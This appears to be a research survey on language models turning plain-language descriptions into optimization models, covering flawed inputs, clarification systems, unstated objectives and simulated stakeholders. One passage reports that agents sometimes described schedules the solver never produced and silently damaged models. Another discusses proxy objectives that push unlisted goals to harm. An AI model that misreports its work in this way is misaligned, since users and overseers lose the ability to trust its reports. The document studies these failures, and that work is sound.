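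Whether a description is complete also depends on how broadly "plausible" is defined. Almost no description is complete under a very broad definition, since a courier could conceivably want the scenic route. A narrower definition uses common sense to rule out most of the alternatives before the test begins.

### An upper limit on accuracy

The limit described earlier for people who send the same text has a short general proof. Suppose a description $d$ has readings $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that lead to different models, and the sender means reading $r_i$ with probability $P(r_i \mid d)$. A translator that has only the text picks $r_i$ with some probability $q(r_i \mid d)$, which can't depend on what this particular sender means. The probability that it picks correctly is therefore

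$$\sum_i q(r_i \mid d)\, P(r_i \mid d) \;\le\; \max_i P(r_i \mid d)$$

The left side is a weighted average of the probabilities $P(r_i \mid d)$, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The translator reaches the limit by always picking the likeliest reading. If 70% of the bakery owners who write "Demand for A is 60" mean a sales ceiling, no translator limited to that text can be right more than 70% of the time. A larger model can't exceed the limit, and neither can more reasoning time or a vote among several models, because none of these adds information about the sender. (In statistics, the remaining 30% is the Bayes error rate.)

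Extra information raises the limit. It could come from the bakery's order book, the owner's answer to a question, or a second person's account of the problem. In an exploratory experiment, She and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 one, two or three flawed descriptions of the same problem, and it found the right solution more often when it had more descriptions to compare.

A benchmark can also avoid the limit by accepting more than one reading. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference under either the whole-number or the fractional assumption. This is fair when the description doesn't specify which assumption applies. But a real user gets only one plan, which may be useless if it calls for two thirds of a truck.

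### Solving problems from 414 flawed descriptions

The most detailed experiment on faulty descriptions comes from She and colleagues. They built AMAO, a system that tries to correct a description before writing a model. They call this step alignment, meaning alignment of the text with the user's intended problem. To test AMAO, they needed descriptions with known faults.

They started from problems in NL4Opt, NLP4LP and MAMO-Complex. A language model rewrote each problem three times in the voice of somebody who only partly knew it. The rewriting process chose from nine personas, including a careless stakeholder, a person passing on secondhand information, and a beginner who confuses goals with rules. It matched each persona with suitable expressions of doubt, such as "if I remember right", and with errors from a list of eight types:

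- a wrong number
- a missing constraint
- a limit in the wrong direction
- a confused unit or time period
- a mix-up between an objective and a constraint
- a mix-up between a hard rule and a preference
- a mix-up between a decision and a fixed input
- an account from too narrow a viewpoint

Each description was meant to contain three errors. A language model and automatic filters screened the results, and pairs of reviewers with operations research backgrounds checked random samples of 30. This produced 2,049 descriptions. The test set consisted of 414 of them, based on 138 original problems. A later check showed that 114 of the 1,242 planned errors in the test set needed no correction or duplicated another error, which left 1,128.

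The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose language model, reached the right optimal value with and without the alignment step. An answer counts as right if it is within 1% of the reference.

| Text and method | NL4Opt | NLP4LP | MAMO-Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, no alignment | 88.7% | 83.5% | 58.4% |
| Flawed text, no alignment | 31.2% | 30.6% | 39.9% |
| Original text, with alignment | 89.1% | 83.7% | 58.1% |
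| Flawed text, with alignment | 45.4% | 41.0% | 49.4% |

Without alignment, accuracy fell by 57.5 points on the NL4Opt problems, 52.9 on NLP4LP and 18.5 on MAMO-Complex. The fall shows how much the usual benchmark scores depend on a correct text. It doesn't mean the language model became worse at translating, because if a description gives the wrong capacity, a faithful translation has the wrong capacity too. The alignment step recovered between 9.5 and 14.2 points and made almost no difference on the original texts, where there was nothing to correct.

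### Errors that the text can and can't resolve

To find out why alignment recovered so little, She et al. separated errors that the text itself can resolve from errors that need outside information. They call an error recoverable if at least one problem specification fits the description and every specification that fits implies the same correction.

Suppose a description gives a budget of "approximately 80" and the true figure is 100. The word "approximately" is a reason to suspect the figure, but it doesn't reveal the true one. If another sentence states the exact total, the error can be corrected. Otherwise, somebody has to ask. The researchers accept evidence for a correction from anywhere in the description and from relationships that must hold, such as a total equaling the sum of its parts. They don't accept typical industry practice, a remembered textbook problem, or the fact that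 a correction makes the model solvable. This is stricter than the test for formulation-completeness, where the word "plausible" allows the use of common sense.

GPT-5.6-Sol labeled the errors in three passes, first without the correct text and then with it to audit the labels. It classed 533 errors as recoverable and 595 as unrecoverable. Most descriptions contained three errors, so just 91 of the 414 had only recoverable ones. She et al. call these descriptions source-sufficient. They made up 43% of the descriptions from MAMO-Complex but only 12 to 13% of those from the other two sets, which probably helps explain why accuracy fell least on MAMO-Complex.

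The next table compares several systems. The first two columns of figures count individual errors, and the last two count whole problems.

| System | Recoverable errors corrected | Unrecoverable errors corrected | Sufficient texts solved | Insufficient texts solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, step-by-step prompting | 46.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in AMAO | 74.7% | 61.1% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
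| Claude Opus 4.6 in AMAO | 77.5% | 62.1% | 72.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-8B in AMAO, specially trained | 91.0% | 68.6% | 81.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-32B in AMAO, specially trained | 94.0% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 53.4% |

Every system did better when the text contained the answer. Problem difficulty can't explain this, because 62% of the sufficient texts came from MAMO-Complex, the hardest of the three sets, compared with 23% of the insufficient ones.

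The best system also located 94.7% of the unrecoverable errors, which it had no sure way to correct. That figure includes errors it then corrected wrongly. Being able to locate such errors would be useful for deciding what to ask.

### Deciding when to ask

AMAO has a separate verifier, a GPT-5.5 model with detailed instructions, which reads the description and decides whether it contains enough information. If it does, the system goes ahead. If not, another GPT-5.5 agent asks the user questions. The verifier's decisions on the test set were:

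| | Verifier accepts the text | Verifier calls for questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text is sufficient | 57 | 34 |
| Text is insufficient | 37 | 286 |

The verifier was right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for a rule of always asking. Its advantage over that rule was that it accepted 94 descriptions without asking questions, but 37 of them lacked information. On the NLP4LP problems, 19 of the 26 descriptions it accepted were insufficient. The system correctly solved 70% of the accepted descriptions that were sufficient and 49% of those that were insufficient. In the insufficient cases it solved, it had evidently either guessed well or made an error that didn't affect the optimum.

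She and colleagues tested the questioning agent separately, telling it which descriptions needed clarification. A rule-based program played the user and answered from hidden records. In some versions it gave complete answers at once, and in others it first gave partial, uncertain, outdated or conflicting information. The agent had up to five rounds. When the information was available, it fully repaired 1,465 of 1,615 cases (90.7%). It referred all 323 cases with unavailable information to a human.

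The agent correctly restored 97.9% of the individual facts. Most of its failures came from introducing a new error or dropping something that had been right while inserting a correction. On a smaller set of tasks, without instructions to preserve existing content, the agent restored 99.4% of the facts but fully repaired only 84% of the descriptions.

With clarification, the number of problems solved correctly rose from 195 of 414 (47.1%) to 303 (73.2%). If the verifier had made no mistakes, accuracy would have reached 76.8%. On the NL4Opt problems, accuracy after clarification was 89.1%, about what DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved on the original texts.

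The total of 73.2% is partly a reconstruction, because she and her colleagues combined the results of separate experiments instead of running the whole system from start to finish. For the 286 insufficient texts that the verifier caught, they used the results after clarification with a fully cooperative user. For the 34 sufficient texts that it wrongly sent for clarification, they assumed that the questions would change nothing, although in real use an unnecessary question could lead to a harmful edit.

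Some of the gain may also have come from repeating the modeling step. When the researchers repeated the modeling and coding for the 91 sufficient texts without changing their wording, they got seven more correct answers. If repetition helped the clarified texts at the same rate, it would account for only about 22 of the 108 additional problems solved.

The simulated user is a bigger limitation. It had a record of every fact in the repairable cases, and the agent's questions came through a prepared list matched to the verifier's report. Real users may not know the answer or understand why the question matters. GPT-5.5 also judged the repairs made by a GPT-5.5 agent. When the team repeated the test five times on a smaller set, the success rate ranged from 87% to 99%.

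The errors were artificial too. Every description was supposed to have three, so the finding that 78% of the texts were insufficient is not an estimate for real requests. The expressions of doubt also marked many of the errors. Removing these expressions, or attaching them to correct statements, lowered the smaller trained model's correction rate from 79% to about 73%, so the model did not depend on them entirely.

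### Can common sense fill the gaps?

One could object that this underestimates a capable language model. People leave out details they expect the listener to fill in, and language models are good at filling them in. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention users who don't specify that the number of employees is a whole number. Xiao and colleagues use a power-generation problem in which each unit has a cost for switching on, so the modeler has to add a constraint that compares each hour with the previous one. No expert would need to ask about that constraint.

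The results from She and colleagues give this objection some support. The trained 32-billion-parameter model corrected 80.4% of the errors that the text didn't resolve. This is consistent with the limit on accuracy. An unrecoverable error has more than one possible correction, but one may be much likelier than the others, and a model that has learned the patterns of typical problems can pick it.

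But the experiment favored such guesses. The intended problems were textbook exercises, so the conventional answer was usually right. The researchers had also trained the model on other problems from the same collections, with errors introduced by the same procedure. It could learn what these problems normally look like and how the procedure tends to alter them. Some corrections are also easy once the model suspects the right sentence. If "at least" is wrong, the answer is probably "at most". With a real description, the model can't be sure that anything is wrong.

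Even so, the same model solved only 53.4% of the insufficient texts, compared with 85.3% of the sufficient ones. A single wrong guess can make the whole formulation wrong. For example, if three independent corrections each succeed 80.4% of the time, all three will succeed only 52% of the time.

Among general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 inside AMAO solved 72.9% of the problems on sufficient texts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. On insufficient texts, they solved 29.9% and 31.9% respectively. The stronger system helped only when the answer was in the text. Newer models may guess better than Opus 4.6, but their accuracy on insufficient texts can't exceed the share of users who intend the most likely interpretation.

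Evidence from outside optimization shows a similar division. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some out of the instructions and checked whether language models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting, where expectations are fairly universal, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveler about the weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

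Yang and colleagues also found that these guesses were unstable. When a developer updated a model, performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% as performance on stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim from the same instructions. Similarly, a company that sends the same description of an optimization problem every month could, after a model update, get a plan based on a different reading of "demand".

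Common sense therefore covers what nearly every user takes for granted, and a system that asked whether the number of employees must be whole would waste people's time. But a language model can't infer from the bakery owner's sentence that this bakery has signed a contract.

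## Objectives the decision-maker does not state

A description can be unambiguous and still leave out something that matters. Suppose a logistics manager asks for the cheapest weekly delivery plan and supplies every distance, wage and truck capacity. Two careful modelers would write equivalent formulations. But the manager also wants most drivers to keep their usual routes, and the request doesn't mention drivers. Stable routes are an unstated objective, meaning something the decision-maker cares about that the description omits.

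The manager's message gives a reader no reason to ask about drivers, whereas the bakery owner's "Demand for A is 60" at least gives a reason to ask what kind of demand the owner means. The manager's message would probably pass the test for formulation-completeness, and the manager might not notice the omission either until the new plan reaches the depot.

### A weight of zero

It's tempting to assume that a goal nobody mentioned will come out somewhere in the middle. But leaving disruption out of the objective is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A solver will then accept any amount of disruption in return for the smallest saving. Suppose the manager has three possible plans:

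| Plan | Cost | Disruption | Cost plus disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| B | 102 | 10 | 112 |
| C | 120 | 0 | 120 |

A model that minimizes cost alone selects plan A. If the manager's true loss is the sum of cost and disruption, A is the worst of the three plans. Compared with B, it saves 2 in cost but adds 30 in disruption.

Including disruption in the model, even with a badly estimated weight, would probably have prevented this. With a weight $w$ on disruption, the plans score $100 + 40w$, $102 + 10w$ and $120$, and B wins for every $w$ between $1/15$ and $1.8$. The true weight is 1, so even a guess ten times too small would lead to the right plan.

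A solution can also do worse on an unlisted goal without doing better on a listed one. Suppose the San Francisco district had asked only for the lowest possible peak load, which is 1,987 students. One schedule that achieves it starts Balboa, Everett and the Transition Training Center at 7:50, Galileo and Cobb at 8:40, and the other five schools at 9:30. The average change in start time is 16.5 minutes. Swapping the 7:50 and 9:30 groups gives the same peak, but the average change rises to 71.5 minutes and the pre-kindergartens open at least an hour and a half earlier than they do now. A solver could return either schedule because the peak is the only objective.

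### When an incomplete objective must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out general conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective leaves a person worse off. Their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, models a human who gives instructions to a powerful robot, but the mathematics applies to any optimizer.

In the model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ must also stay at or above a floor $b_i$. The optimizer receives a proxy for $U$ that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

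Their first theorem covers the case where the optimizer settles on some final state $s^*$. Every unlisted attribute $k$ is then at its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

If an unlisted attribute were above its floor at $s^*$, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. That would improve the proxy, so $s^*$ could not have been the final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result isn't surprising and that the final state may not even be a bad one. The listed gains could be worth the sacrifice. To guarantee harm, they need two further conditions:

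- **The good states are bounded.** For every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- **The floor is low enough.** At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. Conversely, if the good states aren't bounded in this way, the optimizer can pursue some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. The usual reason the condition holds is diminishing returns. Each further unit of a listed good adds less utility for the resources it uses, until the gain no longer makes up for the loss in unlisted goods.

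Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only the first two, which are the easiest to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If none of the four attributes can go below zero, utility is highest when each is at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing the sum of the two attributes in the proxy puts each of them at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

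When a scheduling problem has a finite list of options, the possible loss is limited. The average change in the school problem cannot exceed 83.5 minutes, and the worst of the manager's three plans is 28 points worse than the best. The theorem also assumes that every attribute uses up a shared resource, but in practice improving a listed goal sometimes helps an unlisted one, as when shorter routes also reduce emissions. For ordinary planning problems, then, the theory describes the direction of the error but not its size. An unlisted goal is most at risk when it competes with a listed one and could get much worse.

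Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. One is to hold every unlisted attribute at its current value while the optimizer works. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. This is difficult because nobody has a list of the unlisted attributes. In the school problem, the penalty on changes from today's timetable partly serves the same purpose. Families have arranged childcare, jobs and after-school programs around the present times, so a schedule close to the present one protects many concerns that nobody has written down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that propose limiting optimization power when the objective may be wrong.

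The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the person's check-ins. A proxy made from the attributes the person cares about most at that moment then guarantees a local improvement, and the person can repeat the process from the new state. To do this, they must know at each step which of their goals matter most. Replacing the proxy doesn't help if the optimizer might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, because the only safe instruction is then to switch the optimizer off at once.

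### How many of their own goals people can list

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether people can list what they want from an important decision. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then checked the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The remaining checked items were objectives they recognized as relevant but had not written down themselves.

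| Study | Decision | People analyzed | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Only recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which MBA program to attend (already decided) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | The same, with executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Which summer internship to take (undecided) | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every study, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. Students who were choosing an internship at the time did no better than the other participants, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult others.

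People left out objectives that were important to them. In the second study, participants ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. Of these participants, 35% had failed to list their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. In the internship study, participants rated the importance of objectives they had only recognized at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed and 2.9 for a fake objective included to catch careless answers.

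The master list itself might have created the effect, since almost anything on a sensible list looks relevant once somebody suggests it. Bond and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous and that items checked for show would not have received high importance ratings. They also tested whether low effort explained the short lists. If it did, people who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognized the most afterwards, but the correlation was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant.

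Some list items also overlap. The internship list contains both "Enhances my resume" and "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student who wrote down only one of these hasn't really forgotten the other. Participants could match one of their own entries to several items, which reduces the problem, and the researchers thought people had been generous in claiming matches. But the studies don't separate items that are goals in themselves from those that are only means to those goals, and an optimization model mostly needs the goals. The figure of one half therefore probably overstates the number of separate terms missing from a typical objective function.

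The paper also describes a business case from 1995, when Keeney interviewed twelve executives of Seagate Software, each for about an hour, to find out what the new company should aim for. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted, though that isn't quite the same as each of them personally caring about all 39.

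These studies measured people's lists of objectives, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that people with incomplete lists make worse decisions. A person who forgets an objective can still react when they see an option that does badly on it. A solver can't, so an omission that is harmless in ordinary decision-making could matter more in autoformulation.

In a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tried several ways to get people to list more objectives. Giving people the names of categories helped, and so did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Other prompts helped less. Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of possible objectives and not thinking deeply enough within the range they do consider.

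### Simulated stakeholders with hidden preferences

Unlike the experiments on lists, the school-scheduling study by Drossman and colleagues involved a solver. Its stakeholders were language models playing principals, parents, administrators and transportation coordinators.

Each simulated stakeholder has a private utility function with three parts:

$$U_d(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + w_3 f_3(s)$$

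Here $f_1$ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on when the stakeholder's school starts. The function $f_2$ is 1 if the peak load is within a personal limit and 0 otherwise, and $f_3$ is defined the same way for the average change. The weights add up to 1. To get varied preferences, the researchers started from different efficient schedules and searched for weights and limits that would make each one the best. This produced 109 utility functions.

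Each of the 109 utility functions is used for four stakeholders, one for every combination of two speaking styles and two kinds of feedback, which makes 436 stakeholders in total. A vague speaker talks about hard mornings and avoids numbers, while a precise speaker might ask for a peak below 2,100 students. With binary feedback, the stakeholder learns only whether a proposed schedule is the best attainable. With rich feedback, it also learns its current utility and which of its wishes the schedule meets.

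One decision-maker is a parent at Ortega who speaks vaguely and wants an early start. A 7:50 start is worth 0.252 to this parent, and an 8:40 start is worth 0.126. Keeping the average change within 11.5 minutes is worth 0.416, and keeping the peak below 2,500 students is worth 0.332, but the parent's opening message asks only for an earlier start. The next table gives the parent's utility for the base schedule and for the main proposals made later in the conversation.

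| Schedule | Ortega starts | Average change | Peak load | Utility | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9:30 | 8.5 min | 2,565 | 0.416 | 0.56 |
| Ortega fixed at 7:50 | 7:50 | 19.5 min | 2,453 | 0.584 | 0.78 |
| Ortega fixed at 8:40 | 8:40 | 11.5 min | 2,565 | 0.542 | 0.72 |
| Same, with more change allowed | 8:40 | 14.5 min | 2,560 | 0.126 | 0.17 |
| Galileo and Balboa trade places | 9:30 | 11.5 min | 2,453 | 0.748 | 1.00 |

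The best schedule leaves Ortega at 9:30, the opposite of what the parent first requested. Doing exactly what the parent asked achieves 78% of the available utility. The parent raised the other two concerns only after seeing their effects in a proposed schedule. The best schedule is also the compromise between load and change that no weighting of the two can select.

Drossman and colleagues ran their best optimization agent under three conditions. In a single exchange, the stakeholder sent one message and the agent replied once. In a variant, the stakeholder knew it had only one message and was told to share everything relevant. In the full conversation, the two talked until the stakeholder reached its maximum utility, gave up, or had taken twenty turns. A run succeeded if the best schedule found had the highest attainable utility.

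| Condition | Vague speakers | Precise speakers | All | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base schedule, no exchange | – | – | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| Single exchange | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| Single exchange, told to share everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 0.93 |

The average score is the share of maximum utility that stakeholders obtained. Instructions to share everything helped precise speakers considerably but vague speakers very little. Even so, two thirds of the precise speakers did not get their best schedule.

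### Four agents and three generations of models

The researchers also compared four designs for the optimization agent, all running on GPT-4.1. The simplest was a chatbot that could write and run Python code but had no information about the district, so the stakeholder had to explain the whole problem. The second had instructions containing the school data and a base model. The third also received the solver's output as a readable timetable instead of raw variable values. The fourth had the same instructions and readable output, but instead of writing code it used four fixed tools: set or forbid a school's start time, adjust the weight on load or change, cap either one, and remove a constraint.

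| Agent | Success rate | Average score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| With instructions | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| With instructions and readable output | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| With instructions, readable output and fixed tools | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The plain chatbot often didn't build an optimization model at all and tried schedules one at a time, which works tolerably with ten schools but would be hopeless with a hundred. Agents that received raw output sometimes misread it and reported a schedule the solver hadn't produced. Agents that wrote code sometimes damaged the model in ways the stakeholder couldn't see.

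Newer language models narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest designs:

| Language model | Success with tools | Success of plain chatbot | Solver runs per conversation (with tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.4% | 11.0% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% | 13.4 |

With the tools, GPT-5 ran the solver twice as often as GPT-4.1 but did no better. Drossman and colleagues suggest this is because they had tuned the instructions and tools for GPT-4.1. The stakeholders' messages may instead have limited GPT-5, since even a more capable agent has to work from what they reveal. The plain chatbot kept improving, probably because it had much to gain from better searching.

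### What the conversation results measure

Drossman and colleagues interpret the difference between 26% and 65% as genuine discovery of preferences, which is hard to accept as it stands because the simulated stakeholders had nothing to discover. Each stakeholder's instructions include the complete table of utilities, with limits and weights. The standard instructions also forbid the stakeholder to share or even imply these values, and the version for the share-everything test builds on the standard one. The low score in that test may therefore partly reflect conflicting instructions. A real principal who had such a table could hand it over and solve the problem in one exchange.

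Real people don't have the table, which makes single exchanges harder for them, and they also lack the feedback tool. A simulated stakeholder can test any complete schedule and learn whether a better one exists, which no parent can do. Among vague speakers using the best agent, 69.7% succeeded with rich feedback and 44.0% with binary feedback. Real decision-makers may well be closer to the lower figure, or below it.

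A conversation also allows more attempts, and the researchers counted the best schedule found at any point. The agent with tools ran the solver about six times per conversation. If six independent attempts each had the success rate of a single exchange, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.167)^6 \approx 0.67$$

which is almost exactly the result for conversations. Repeated attempts for the same stakeholder wouldn't really be independent. Some stakeholders want schedules that an agent would hardly ever propose without guidance, so blind retries would probably do worse than this. But the study has no condition with several attempts and no feedback, and that is the comparison needed to separate learning from luck.

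There is some evidence that the content of the feedback also matters. Vague speakers with binary feedback succeeded less often than those with rich feedback, even though their conversations were longer (8.5 turns against 6.2).

A less obvious limitation is the narrow range of preferences that could be hidden. Every stakeholder cares only about its own school's start time, the peak load and the average change. Every agent except the plain chatbot began with a model that already contained load and change, and the tools could cap both and fix any school's time. These agents therefore had to find out which of the three known concerns mattered and what the limits were, but never had to discover a concern missing from the model, such as the manager's drivers or a clash with an after-school program. The tools' success in this study doesn't show how they would handle an objective their designers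 hadn't thought of.

Finally, the study covers one problem with ten schools, and most of the conversations took place in the summer of 2025. Drossman and colleagues expect conversation to be more valuable on larger problems, but they didn't test this. It seems likely, since a stakeholder can't judge a large schedule at a glance.

### Later studies

The closest thing to a replication is *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Ceyhan also used a language model to play a decision-maker whose preferences were scored by a hidden function, but on different problems: choosing items under capacity limits and dividing a set into groups. ParetoChat turns requests in ordinary language into solver settings, shows the result and asks for a reaction. Ceyhan compared it with older interactive methods that require structured input, such as target values for each objective.

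The conversational system, ParetoChat, needed fewer proposed solutions, but their quality was less consistent. Extra rounds improved the results, which supports the finding that repeated proposals help. These results don't address missing objectives, because ParetoChat deliberately keeps the objectives fixed and doesn't let the user add constraints. When Ceyhan tried it on past courier assignments, it also mistranslated some preferences, which led to a recommendation that users be able to see and correct the settings.

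Ge and colleagues tested whether a system could recover hidden requirements before modeling begins. Their system, InterOPT, records gaps in the formulation and uses that record to decide what to ask and when to stop. In the benchmark's structured Choice setting, it recovered the exact requirements more often than untrained alternatives. In free-form conversation it was competitive but not consistently better, and it still made unstated assumptions. Offering options might also help people who find it easier to recognize a goal than to come up with one, though a simulated user's answers are weak evidence for that.

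The stakeholders in the school study had a definite utility for every schedule, whereas some simulated users in She and colleagues' experiment didn't have the answer. Neither group shows how real people would respond.

### Simulated users and real ones

The best evidence on that question comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers change flights or return purchases. The customer is normally a language model with written instructions. The researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all of whom dealt with the same agent.

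The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, because they were more cooperative and supplied more detail at the start. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Newer or stronger models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

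The scoring rule had problems too. τ-bench counts a conversation as successful if the final database matches the expected one, but people judged 71% of the officially failed conversations to be successful and a third of the officially successful ones to be failures or only partial successes. A hidden utility function in a school study could differ from a real parent's satisfaction in the same way.

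Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the user simulator can change an agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose these tasks evenly from six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to tasks where it always did, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by construction. With American participants, the average was 45.2%.

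The averages are similar because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of the Americans. Part of this is probably chance, because five runs per task are too few to measure difficulty well, and extreme results tend to move toward the middle on a second try. But chance can't explain the differences between groups of people doing the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users matched the second group less closely.

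The same bias could easily affect the school study, where a patient stakeholder explains its objections turn after turn. Real parents might give up sooner or answer in a few words, which would lower the 65% for conversations. The 17% for single exchanges might also fall, since simulated users tend to put more into their opening messages than people do. Conversation could therefore still have an advantage even if both figures are too high. However, Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other settings. Customer service differs from scheduling a school district, and the participants in both studies were playing roles, with instructions that told them what to want.

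Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For the school problem, this could mean having a few dozen parents and principals use both the plain chatbot and the agent with tools. Scoring the results would be harder than in the simulation, because a real parent has no utility table. The researchers could assign preferences to the participants, but that would remove the unstated objectives. Otherwise, they would have to ask participants whether they are satisfied with the schedule, which would not show whether they would have preferred one they never saw.

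## Goals that form or change during the work

The simulated stakeholders in the school study had settled preferences from the first message. Real parents or principals may not, and what they want may change between the first meeting and the district's adoption of a schedule. Drossman and colleagues call problem descriptions that change in this way "evolving". The term covers several different events, some of which don't change the intended model.

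### Five kinds of change

When several people have a say, the best choice at time $t$ can be written as

$$s^*_t = \arg\max_{s \in F_t} \; W\big(U_1(s), \dots, U_n(s)\big)$$

Here $F_t$ is the set of options possible at time $t$, $U_i(s)$ is how much person $i$ values option $s$, and $W$ is the rule for combining the views of the $n$ people. A goal can seem to change because one of these changes, or because somebody learns about one that has stayed the same.

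| Event | Example | What changes | Is there a fixed intended model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what is feasible | A principal finds out that a 9:30 start at Everett rules out a small average change | Only what the person knows about $F_t$ | Yes, if they already know how they would compromise |
| Noticing a preference one already had | A logistics manager sees the new plan and thinks of the drivers' usual routes | Only what the person knows about $U_i$ | Yes |
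| Forming a preference on seeing options | A parent who never thought about bus costs compares two schedules and starts to care | $U_i$ itself | No |
| A change in circumstances | A state passes a law about start times | $F_t$ | One for each period |
| A shift in whose view counts | A school board approves a plan and families then object | The list of people, or $W$ | Perhaps one per person, but none for the group until it has a rule |

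The first kind appears in one of Drossman and colleagues' conversations. Everett's simulated principal wants a 9:30 start and a smaller average change, and the agent replies that with Everett at 9:30 the average can't go below 16 minutes (the exact minimum is 16.5). The principal still wants the same things, but now has to choose between a 9:30 start with an average change of 16.5 minutes and an 8:40 start with 11.5. If they have no view on which is better, the first kind turns into the third.

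San Francisco's school schedules are a real example of changed circumstances. According to a Georgia Tech student poster on the schedules, California mandated later start times from the 2022–23 school year. The law bars most high schools from starting before 8:30 and most middle schools before 8:00. The base schedule in the simplified ten-school problem starts Galileo High and Everett Middle at 7:50, so the district couldn't use it now. With the law added as hard constraints and the same equal weights, the best schedule moves both schools to 8:40 and Balboa High to 9:30. The peak load rises from 2,565 students to 3,162, and the average change from 8.5 minutes to 19.5. The old model was right until the law took effect, and because nobody's priorities changed, a clear sentence about the law is enough to repair it.

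Disagreement is harder to fix with a sentence. Three people can rank the same three schedules for the ten schools differently. The schedules are the base schedule, one where Galileo and Balboa trade places, and one that also moves Lick to 9:30. A parents' representative who wants as little change as possible ranks them in that order. A transportation coordinator who wants the lowest peak ranks them in the reverse order. A Galileo parent wants a later start there, which both changed schedules provide, and otherwise prefers less change, so this parent ranks the simple trade first and the base schedule last.

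Each of the three has a definite intended model. If they vote on pairs of schedules, the simple trade beats each of the others two to one, even though no weighting of load and change can select it. If the coordinator alone decides, Lick moves. Three complete and unambiguous messages would still not determine the schedule, because none of them includes the choice of $W$.

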